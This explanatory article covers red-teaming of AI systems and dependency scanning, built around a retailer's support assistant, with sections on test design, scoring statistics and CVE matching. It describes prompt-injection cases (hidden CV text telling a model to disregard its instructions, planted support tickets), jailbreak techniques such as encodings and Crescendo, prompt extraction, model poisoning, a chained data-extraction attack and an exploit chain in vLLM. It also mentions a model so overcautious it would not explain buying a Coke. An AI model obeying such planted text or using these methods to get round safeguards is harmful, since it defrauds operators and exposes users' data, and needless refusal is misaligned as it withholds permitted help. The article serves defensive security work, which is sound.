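# Red-teaming machine-learning models and scanning their software dependencies as routine security practice

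## What the two tests examine

Red-teaming and dependency scanning both test the security of software built around a machine-learning model. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers, or as unlucky users, and try to make the system fail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it for AI as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws, unwanted behaviour and risks of misuse. Dependency scanning checks a system's dependencies, which are the outside software it needs in order to run. A scanner lists each dependency and its version, then compares them with public records of known flaws. Vendors sell such scanners under the name software composition analysis.

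A red team searches for failures that nobody has listed, while a scanner checks an inventory of software dependencies against a list of published flaws. Neither can certify a system as safe. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. A clean scan doesn't rule out flaws that nobody has found and published.

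### A support assistant, layer by layer

Suppose an online retailer runs a support assistant on its website. Customers ask it where an order is or request a refund, and it answers in ordinary language. The assistant uses an open-weight model, which the retailer downloaded and runs on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to run.

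A customer's message first reaches the application code, which the company's own programmers wrote. The application adds a system prompt, which gives standing instructions such as to be polite and to refund only orders less than thirty days old. It also adds passages found by searching the company's help pages and old support tickets, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It then sends all this text to a gateway package, a ready-made component that checks credentials and forwards requests to the model. An inference library behind the gateway loads the model's weights and generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

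Sometimes the reply is a request to use a tool. The assistant has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model, which writes the answer the customer reads.

Below all this is software the customer never notices. The gateway and the inference library are Python packages that depend on other packages, which have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies. Some packages are thin wrappers around compiled libraries, machine code that does the heavy arithmetic or decodes images. A container image bundles all these programs with the operating-system components they need. These lower layers can be very large. *A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools* (2021) cites a 2020 audit of 1,546 commercial codebases, in which 98%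 contained open-source packages, 528 of them on average, and 84% contained at least one publicly known flaw.

Most AI systems, from chatbots to self-driving cars, are built this way, with one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest part, whether it is in the model or the software around it. Someone who wants an undeserved refund from the assistant can try to talk the model into it or look for a security flaw in the gateway.

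### Flaws that have a patch

A flaw is a mistake in a system that somebody can use to cause harm. An exploit is the input or program that does so, and a patch is the change that removes the flaw. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with all three from Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's AI products before others do. The team found that an AI application for processing video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a library for handling video files. That version had a flaw that let an outsider make the server send requests into its own internal network. The exploit was a specially crafted video file that an attacker could upload, and the attack did not involve the model. To patch the flaw, the service moved to a secure version of FFmpeg. It also ran the component in an isolated environment without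 access to network resources.

A scanner can flag an old library only if somebody has recorded what is wrong with it. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, which lets people and programs tell that they mean the same one. For example, CVE-2017-5638 is a flaw in the web framework Apache Struts 2 that attackers used to break into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Advisory databases, such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), record which versions each flaw affects. If a database lists every release of the gateway before 1.5 as affected, and the assistant's container holds release 1.4, the scanner reports a finding, which is a result awaiting somebody's decision. The exposure time runs from when the flawed release went live until the company fixes it.

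Outside packages can be malicious, meaning that somebody made the release to do harm, as well as accidentally flawed. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), part of a guide from a non-profit software security foundation, describes how attackers used PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, to trick model developers into downloading a tampered dependency of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Updating promptly is the usual remedy for an accidental flaw, but it does not protect against a malicious package, because the newest release may be the harmful one.

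### Flaws that have none

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. Bullwinkel's team found a simple one in a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused a request for illegal content when the testers typed it, but often complied when they overlaid the instructions as text on an image.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. An attacker could use the same trick on the support assistant to get a refund, by hiding instructions in an old ticket that the document search picks up.

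OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but the programmer Simon Willison argued in a March 2024 post that the two are different. The distinction helps testers because a customer can type anything they like, while an outsider must first get text into the documents.

Prompt injection works because the system prompt, the documents and the customer's message all reach the model as one run of text. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers fixed SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data separate, but a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. If so, the company has to plan for the worst an attacker could do with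 direct access to the assistant's tools, which here is issuing refunds.

Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that small code changes often fix ordinary software flaws, while many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. They concede that the distinction is not sharp, since Spectre, a class of processor flaws, has no general patch either. The industry copes with Spectre by blocking particular exploits and making the rest harder to carry out.

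Model flaws can also be intermittent, whereas an outdated copy of FFmpeg is either present or not. A model can refuse a request nine times and grant it on the tenth, so testers repeat an attack and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the tester's stated goal.

Security practitioners worry about both kinds of flaw. OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and supply-chain risk, which includes flawed and malicious packages, fourth (SC Media, 2026). The ranking relies heavily on judgement. OWASP noted that prompt injection would miss the top ten on recorded incidents alone, and explained that teams work hard to defend against the attack, so fewer clean cases become public (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

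### Which layers each test reaches

The table shows which layers of the support assistant each test can reach in principle. People disagree about how much of a system a red team should test.

| Layer | Red-teaming | Dependency scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Reaches whatever behaviour the testers manage to provoke | Does not reach behaviour; a scan of the file may find harmful code |
| Instructions | Testers try to override them or extract them | Has nothing to match |
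| Documents | Reaches them if testers may plant text | Has nothing to match |
| Tools | Testers try to misuse them, for instance to get an unearned refund | Reaches only the packages that the tools import |
| Application code | Reaches flaws that a tester's input can trigger | Does not reach the company's own code |
| Python packages | Reaches them if testers also attack the server | Reaches them, transitive ones included |
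| Compiled libraries | Reaches them if testers also attack the server | Reaches those whose name and version the scanner can identify |
| Container image | Reaches it if testers also attack the server | Reaches its operating-system packages |

Neither test covers the model's weights well. An attacker can poison a model by tampering with its training or its weights so that a chosen trigger phrase sets off a chosen behaviour. NIST holds that scanning model files helps against some supply-chain risks but that finding poisoned behaviour requires new methods. OWASP calls models binary black boxes and says that inspecting the file offers little assurance. Red-teaming does not solve this, because a tester would have to happen upon the trigger. Both tests also cover the company's own application code poorly. Advisory databases have no entries for it, and a red team finds only the mistakes that its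 inputs happen to reach, so the company still needs ordinary code review.

OWASP's supply-chain guidance recommends scanning components for vulnerabilities and patching them, as well as extensively red-teaming any third-party model for the buyer's intended uses. It also recommends a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, so that the company can check whether software it already runs contains a newly published flaw.

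If the company rents its model through an API, an interface over which its programs send requests to the provider's servers, its container no longer holds the weights, the inference library or the compiled libraries that supported them. The scan therefore has less to check. Flaws in those parts still matter, but the provider has to find and patch them, and the customer mostly has to trust that it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention one such flaw, in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, that let an eavesdropper reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the tokens. Only a safer way of transmitting the data could fix it, and no scan of a customer's own packages would have found it.

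Renting the model changes red-teaming less. Testers can still attack the instructions, the documents and the refund tool. They lose access to the weights, so they can't use methods that compute from them how to alter an input, though Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handmade attacks often work as well or better. Attackers lose that access too, whereas anyone can download an identical copy of an open-weight model and practise on it before attacking the real assistant. But a provider can replace the model behind an API, and earlier red-team results then apply to a model the company no longer uses. An open-weight model stays the same until the company replaces it.

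### Where the practices came from

Dependency scanning grew out of a change in how people write programs. For decades, programmers talked about reusing software far more than they reused it. In *Our Software Dependency Problem*, Cox (2019) observed that developers now reused other people's code every day, mostly without examining the practice. The fear of a planted weakness is much older. In 1974, US Air Force reviewers of the Multics operating system concluded that a tiny change to one innocent-looking function could give whoever knew the right input access to the core of the machine (Cox, *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*).

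Scanning also needed agreed names for vulnerabilities. In 1998, a dozen leading organisations each had their own name for the same flaw in a web phone-book program, according to the CVE Program's *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*. In January 1999 the MITRE Corporation, which was trying to choose security tools for its own network, proposed a single reference list, which became CVE. Commercial scanning matured later. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) still called it an emerging subfield, when up to 80% of a typical application was third-party code. The paper already identified false alarms as a problem. These arise when a scanner flags a transitive dependency that the application installs but never uses in a vulnerable way.

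*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and during the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to do similar assessments of their own systems.

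Red-teaming spread to machine learning around 2018. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested red-team exercises for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models. Microsoft established its AI red team the same year. At first the team looked for conventional security flaws and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misjudges it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its testers now also play users who mean no harm, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice.

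## How a deployed model is red-teamed

The retailer decides to red-team its live support assistant. The testers agree on which harm to look for and who might cause it, get permission, and build a safe copy of the assistant. They then attack the copy, score its replies and report the results. The retailer fixes what it can, the testers try again, and each attack that worked becomes a regular test.

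### Choosing a harm and an attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage an attack would do in the real world and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it, rather than simply working through a list of known attacks. They argue that this makes findings more likely to matter outside the test. For the retailer, the damage could be refunds paid to customers who aren't owed them, or a stranger reading a customer's home address.

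Red-teamers can narrow their search for vulnerabilities by considering what the system can do and where the company uses it. A model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write a story. Small models often can't read base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so testing them with encoded instructions wastes time. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series generally followed instructions better, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

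The team also has to define success precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had treated as forbidden political uses of a chatbot. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The retailer would have the same problem with "The assistant handles refunds badly", so a better criterion is "The refund tool pays out on an order more than thirty days old".

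Microsoft's red team describes each attack under five headings. The table applies them to Microsoft's own example and to the support assistant.

| Heading | Microsoft's example | The support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System (what the team tests) | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | A copy of the assistant, with its documents and both tools |
| Actor (whom the testers imitate) | A scammer | A customer who wants money back on an old order |
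| Tactics, techniques and procedures (the stages, methods and exact steps) | Send an email whose hidden instructions make the assistant output a malicious link | File a support ticket with hidden instructions, then ask a question that makes the search retrieve it |
| Weakness (what makes the attack possible) | The model struggles to tell its instructions from the text it is reading | The same, and the application carries out any refund the model requests |
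| Impact (the damage) | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks | Lost money |

A user can cause a failure without meaning to. A confused customer might describe an order so unclearly that the assistant refunds the wrong one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, yet most research assumes an attacker. In one operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand to see which genders the model drew in each role.

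### Permission and a safe copy

Attacking a computer system without its owner's consent is a crime in many countries, so the team needs written permission. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, restricts the company's testing service to code and other assets that the customer owns or has express authority to test. The retailer owns its application and runs the model itself, so it can give most of the consent. If it rented the model, it would also have to check the provider's terms. Majumdar and colleagues recommend rules of engagement for testers, along with a safe harbour, which protects people who test in good faith. The retailer's rules might list the accounts testers may use and the steps to take if a real customer's data turns up.

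The company also decides how much to show the testers. A dishonest customer sees only the chat window. Any attacker can download the model's weights, so the testers may as well have them. An outsider would have to extract the system prompt, so giving it to the testers saves time, which is fine as long as the report says they had it.

The safe copy runs the same model version, system prompt, documents and tools as the live assistant, but it holds invented customers and orders, and its refund tool writes to a log instead of moving money. The copy includes the tools because some risks, such as an assistant taking actions it shouldn't, show up only when they are present, according to the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. CSET also suggests testing a version with its guardrails removed. If attacks fail equally often on both versions, the guardrails may be adding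 no protection.

### The attacks

To attempt a jailbreak, testers may put the forbidden request in a story or give the model a role to play, disguise the request with an encoding, or write it in a language that safety training barely covered. They may also spread it over a long conversation, starting with harmless questions and asking for slightly more each time. Microsoft calls this method Crescendo.

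To attempt a prompt injection, testers plant text in a support ticket or a help page. Tickets are easier to use because any customer can file one.

To test for leaks of private data, red-teamers try to get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, another customer's order, or passages the model memorised during training. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat training data, and OpenAI changed the product only after they had published their findings, 90 days after first reporting the problem.

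Misuse of tools matters most for this assistant, because a tool can spend money. *How to red team LLM Agents*, a guide from the makers of the testing tool Promptfoo, describes how to check whether an attacker can trick an agent into reaching data or functions beyond its scope. A tester might log in as one customer and ask about another customer's order number. If the assistant answers, much of the fault is in the application code, which should have checked who owned the order before running the search.

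Some AI systems contain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. If the retailer uses one to check photographs of damaged goods, testers would alter a photograph until the classifier got it wrong. They can do this without mathematics. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that may have been built to fool a phishing detector, in which the attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching company logos.

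Testers can also attack the ordinary software around the model, as Microsoft's team did when it found the outdated video library. The most damaging attacks often combine several families of attack. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompt injections in a little-used language to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testers who tried only one of these steps could have missed the danger.

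### What people do and what tools do

Tools help most with running large numbers of attacks. They generate variants of an attack, run conversations with the target model and score its replies. Three widely used tools are garak, Promptfoo and PyRIT.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts that each test for a particular weakness. Components called buffs can encode, paraphrase or translate a prompt before garak sends it. Garak collects five replies per prompt by default, and detectors check each reply for the relevant failure. One probe family tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. In NVIDIA's sample results, an older GPT-3 model was susceptible to instructions in only two encodings, while the newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible, which illustrates how new abilities bring new weaknesses.

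Promptfoo starts from a description of the application. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, plugins generate attacks for each type of weakness, strategies determine how they are delivered, and a language model grades the replies. If an attack fails, the tool writes a follow-up based on the earlier attempts, and it continues until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. In the online shop example in Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming*, the user writes down a policy, such as no refunds outside the rules, and the tool generates attacks meant to break it. The company says multi-turn attacks routinely add 70–90% more successes, though that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

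Microsoft's *PyRIT* combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for human testers and a programming framework for custom attacks. It can test a model on its own or a complete application through its web page. Its documentation also describes a database that stores every conversation and score, which helps testers reproduce findings. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a hands-on review by the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, found that the tool handled long conversations, scoring and logging well. It was weaker at tracking an agent's internal state and analysing behaviour over long periods, so it could miss an instruction planted on Monday that takes effect on Friday.

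People still decide which harms to look for and whether a strange reply matters. Bullwinkel's team wanted to know whether a model could run a phone scam. No standard set of test prompts covered that, so they built a working scam caller by jailbreaking the model, giving it persuasion techniques, and connecting it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The team also relies on human testers to judge how someone in distress would take a chatbot's reply.

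### Scoring the replies

An attack is easy to score when the log shows whether it worked. If the log records a refund on an order from last year, for example, the attack succeeded, whatever the assistant said about it. The retailer should prefer goals of this kind where it can. When the harm is in the assistant's words, a person or a program has to judge them, and a large exercise produces far too many for people to read.

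Early tools searched a model's replies for specific strings. PyRIT, for example, at first looked for a leaked password, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal (Song 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). Microsoft's team then used a language model as the judge. It wrongly flagged some replies that were off-topic or only sounded dangerous, and it missed harmful content behind polite disclaimers.

A scorer's precision is the share of the replies it flags that really are successes for the attacker, and its recall is the share of real successes that it flags. In Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, which compares PyRIT's scorers with human labels, the best configuration on a combined measure had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.96. It counted any reply other than a refusal as a success, so about a quarter of its flags were false. Another configuration, which asked a model whether the reply had achieved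 the attacker's goal, had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of 0.70.

Different scorers can give very different results on the same replies. Gao (2026) tested several on 596 replies labelled by people in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the successful attacks but flagged too many replies. Three general-purpose models rarely raised false alarms, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks.

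High overall accuracy can hide missed jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), automatic scoring agreed with people on 89% of 600 replies but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. Fewer than half of the replies were jailbreaks, so agreement on the harmless ones raised the overall rate. The scorer missed 33% of true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise found that model judges assess hate speech well enough but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team brings in experts.

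False positives become a serious problem when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If ten of 1,000 attempts on the support assistant succeed, such a scorer would flag nine of them and 297 of the 990 harmless replies, so only about 3% of its 306 flags would be real successes.

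Scoring errors also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues write the attack success rate that a scorer will report, on average, as

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. But it makes a different mix of errors on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A retailer choosing between two models could easily base its choice on a difference that doesn't exist.

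The remedy is to have people label a sample of the tested system's replies and report the scorer's precision and recall on that sample. Promptfoo says that the most common cause of false flags is too little detail in the description of the application. If the description omits the thirty-day rule, the grader can't distinguish a proper refund from an improper one.

### Counting attempts

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

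| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |

By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, so it will probably miss a weakness that appears in one reply in ten. An attacker who can retry all night will probably find a weakness that appears in only one reply in a hundred. Limiting how often a customer can retry is therefore a defence, even though it doesn't change the model.

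The formula also shows why a success rate means little unless the tester reports the number of tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The study had picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request for its own method, but the rival got only one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a similar model 50 times each, with the randomness setting turned up high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

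The team should record results for each request, because an average success rate can hide whether repetition helps the attacker. A 1% average might mean that every request works once in a hundred tries, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Repetition helps a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second.

If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is the value at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. So 300 attempts without a refund are still compatible with a success rate of 1%. If the scorer misses about a quarter of real successes, the bound rises to about 1.3%.

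Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. A model that fails once in a thousand trials would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful prompts, 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

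A test can have fewer independent trials than prompts. If a tester rewrites one attack 25 times, the variants tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur shows that with groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, so the rough bound rises from 1% to more than 3%. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from scratch, ideally with a different tester.

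A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a system is safe if the company knows how good its testers are. Kaur recommends that the team try its methods on a positive control, a system with a known weakness. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. The version without guardrails that CSET recommends could serve as the control.

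### Reporting, fixing and retesting

A written finding should include enough detail for somebody else to repeat the attack. For the planted ticket, the report would give Microsoft's five headings, the full transcript, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the number of attempts and successes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues, sets a minimum for the report on the whole exercise. That report should state the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests it ran on the system.

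A red team's results depend on whether it counts prompts or replies. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful replies on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt and scored all 1,640, but they counted prompts. The rate per reply matters because users receive replies, and it can't be calculated from the published figures.

The retailer could then add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in tickets. This takes a minute, but the next attacker may get around it. Alternatively, the retailer could put the thirty-day rule into the application code, so that the refund tool rejects old orders whatever the model outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model which reads untrusted text can produce any output, and on that assumption the second fix is much better. It doesn't stop the injection,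 but it removes the impact that the team started from. An attacker could still get a refund on a recent order that arrived in perfect condition, so the company might also have a person approve large refunds.

Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations needn't fix every risk a red team finds, but should track each one, rank it, and check that the fixes don't cause new problems. Without these steps, they write, red-teaming is only a performance. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites one such problem, a model so cautious that it wouldn't explain how to buy a can of Coke. After the refund fix, testers should confirm that customers with valid claims still get their money.

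Retesting means running the original attack again, along with variants, because a fix may block one wording and leave the rest. Each attack has to be repeated, since a single failure could be luck. If an attack used to work one time in ten, it must fail 29 times in a row before the probability of that happening without any improvement drops below the usual 5% threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of attack and repair a break-fix cycle, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. The aim is to make attacks cost more than they bring in, since they don't expect the cycle to produce an unbreakable system.

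The Strands Agents documentation recommends keeping every successful attack as a regression suite, a set of tests that programmers rerun to catch old faults that come back. The retailer can run its suite automatically whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool. But the developers will have fixed these cases, so passing the suite is little evidence that the model can resist new attacks, and people still have to look for those.

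### Benchmarks, penetration tests and scope

A saved suite is in effect a small private benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on many systems to compare them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that benchmarks can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming can discover new ones, such as the scam caller, but it takes much more human work. One reproducible refund on an old order is enough to show a flaw, so discovery needs no statistics, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticisms. Problems arise when a team turns its discoveries into a percentage and compares it with another team's.

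Penetration testing is an older security service in which hired experts try to break into a computer system. They might, for example, get into the retailer's server through the gateway package. Red-teaming can include penetration testing, and in cybersecurity it usually means imitating a particular attacker's methods to reach a particular target. People also use the term for AI testing that involves no break-in, such as playing a distressed customer. CSET notes that practitioners disagree on whether testing without an adversary counts as red-teaming, so anyone commissioning a red team should ask what the supplier means by the term.

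They should also ask what the supplier will test. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues criticize most exercises for attacking a model on its own and ignoring the system and people around it. They call testing the model micro-level red-teaming, and distinguish it from macro-level red-teaming, which covers seven stages from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the earliest stage, a macro-level team might ask why the retailer's assistant needs the power to issue refunds at all. If the company decides that it doesn't, it can leave that power out and prevent the attacks that rely on it before anyone writes a test prompt.

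Testing the model alone is still useful. The developer of an open-weight model can't know what tools its users will attach, so it can test little else. The retailer knows which tools its model uses, and its worst failures depend on the ticket search and the refund tool. The paper acknowledges that its broader version of red-teaming is hard to coordinate, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

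### The charge of security theatre

Red-teaming has so many meanings that a company can say it has red-teamed a product and tell its customers almost nothing, Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024. They reviewed 104 research papers and six public exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what to report. The US government's executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but left the same questions open. The researchers concluded that using the term as a catch-all answer to safety concerns "verges on security theater", meaning a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them.

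Their six cases partly support the charge. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour, and none had its full cost disclosed. Some testers with little time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. The researchers warn that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", but concede that companies may do better work in private. They also found that in every case red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so their complaint is mainly about how people define and discuss the practice.

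One proposal is a list of questions to settle before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Beforehand, the team names the exact version under test, the threat, and the level of risk it would accept. During the exercise, it records the testers' instructions, access and time. Afterwards, it says who will fix each problem and how to tell whether the fix worked. These details let others check the claim that a model was red-teamed. For example, a retailer might report that testers with ordinary customer accounts made 300 independent attempts to get its assistant to refund an order older than thirty days, that three succeeded, and that none of 300 attempts succeeded after the fix. A critic could reply that the testers should have had the model's weights, or that zero successes in 300 attempts is still compatible with a 1% success rate.

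Such rules work only if companies follow them, and few seem to. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one measure with exact counts of both failures and trials. Reporting rules also cannot make a company act on the results. Feffer and colleagues observe that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while an outside team that would recommend it often lacks the power to stop one. Their question bank therefore also covers who is responsible for each fix and how they are held accountable.

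## How a dependency scan works on AI software

A thorough red-teaming exercise still leaves the retailer without a list of the published flaws in the packages under its assistant. A dependency scan produces that list. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Build an inventory of every component in the system, with its exact version.
2. Add each component's own dependencies, then theirs, until nothing new turns up.
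3. Convert every name and version into the form that the advisory databases use.
4. Look up the published flaws for each component, and report a finding wherever the installed version falls in the affected range.
5. Rank the findings by how much they matter to this system.
6. For each finding, upgrade the component, isolate it, or accept the flaw and write down why.

A scanner automates the first four steps. The last two need somebody who knows how the company uses each component.

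### Taking the inventory

The retailer can take its inventory from several places. The requirements file names the packages its programmers chose, often with a loose version requirement such as "1.4 or later". A lock file records the exact version of every package the installer picked, including transitive ones. The list of packages installed on the server also shows anything somebody added by hand, and a scan of the container image adds the operating-system packages. An SBOM can store any of these lists in a standard format.

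A scanner that starts from the requirements file has to work out the transitive dependencies itself, and this often fails. *PyPitfall* (2025) attempted it for about 616,000 packages on PyPI and could not resolve 38.6% of them. Some required packages that no longer existed, and others needed a newer version of Python than the test machine had. Scanning the finished container image works better for the retailer, because by then the installer has chosen a version of every package.

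### Matching names and versions

Suppose the image holds these four invented packages. The last one resizes the photographs of damaged goods that customers send in.

| Package | Version | Why it is there | Published flaw | Scan result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gateway | 1.4 | Declared | Before 1.5, a malformed key skips the credential check | Finding, and a real problem |
| textserve (the inference library) | 0.13.0 | Declared | From 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, a crafted video can run commands on the server | Finding, but the assistant never decodes video |
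| formread | 2.10.1 | The gateway needs it | Before 2.9.3, a very long form freezes the server | No finding, correctly |
| photofix | 3.2 | Declared | None under this name | No finding, though it contains an old image decoder with a known flaw |

A package matches when

first affected version ≤ installed version < first fixed version.

The scanner has to compare versions number by number. If it compared them as text, it would place 2.10.1 before 2.9.3 and raise a false alarm about formread.

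Mismatched package names cause worse trouble. Programmers install PyTorch from PyPI under the name "torch", but GitHub's advisory for a PyTorch flaw in January 2026 listed the affected package as "pytorch" (OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026)). OSV is an open database that gathers advisories from many others. A scanner that searched GitHub's data for "torch" would have missed the flaw. The Python community's advisory database filed it correctly under "torch" and marked every release from 1.0.0 to 2.9.1 as affected (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026)).

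The textserve row copies the version range of a real flaw in vLLM, a popular inference library. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an attacker could take over a vLLM server by sending it the address of a malicious video. vLLM passed the video to OpenCV, an image-processing package, which decoded it with its own copy of FFmpeg. A crafted frame of 150 by 64 pixels made the decoder write 9,600 bytes into a space meant for 2,400. The overflow replaced a pointer that later determined which code the server ran. A default installation required no password. Servers without a video model weren't affected, but a scanner that checks only package versions can't detect which model a server runs.

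### Ranking the findings

The retailer now has two findings, but a real system may have hundreds. Several scores help rank them, and each measures something different.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates from 0 to 10 how bad a flaw is in itself. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays within the part of the system that contains it, the formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user action

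impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scorer picks a category for each factor, and the standard supplies the number. Anyone on the network can easily exploit the vLLM flaw without an account or any action by a user, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. All three losses are total and count 0.56 each, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum rounds up to 9.8. If a user has to do something first, the last factor drops to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. The January 2026 PyTorch flaw, which requires a victim to load a malicious file, has this score.

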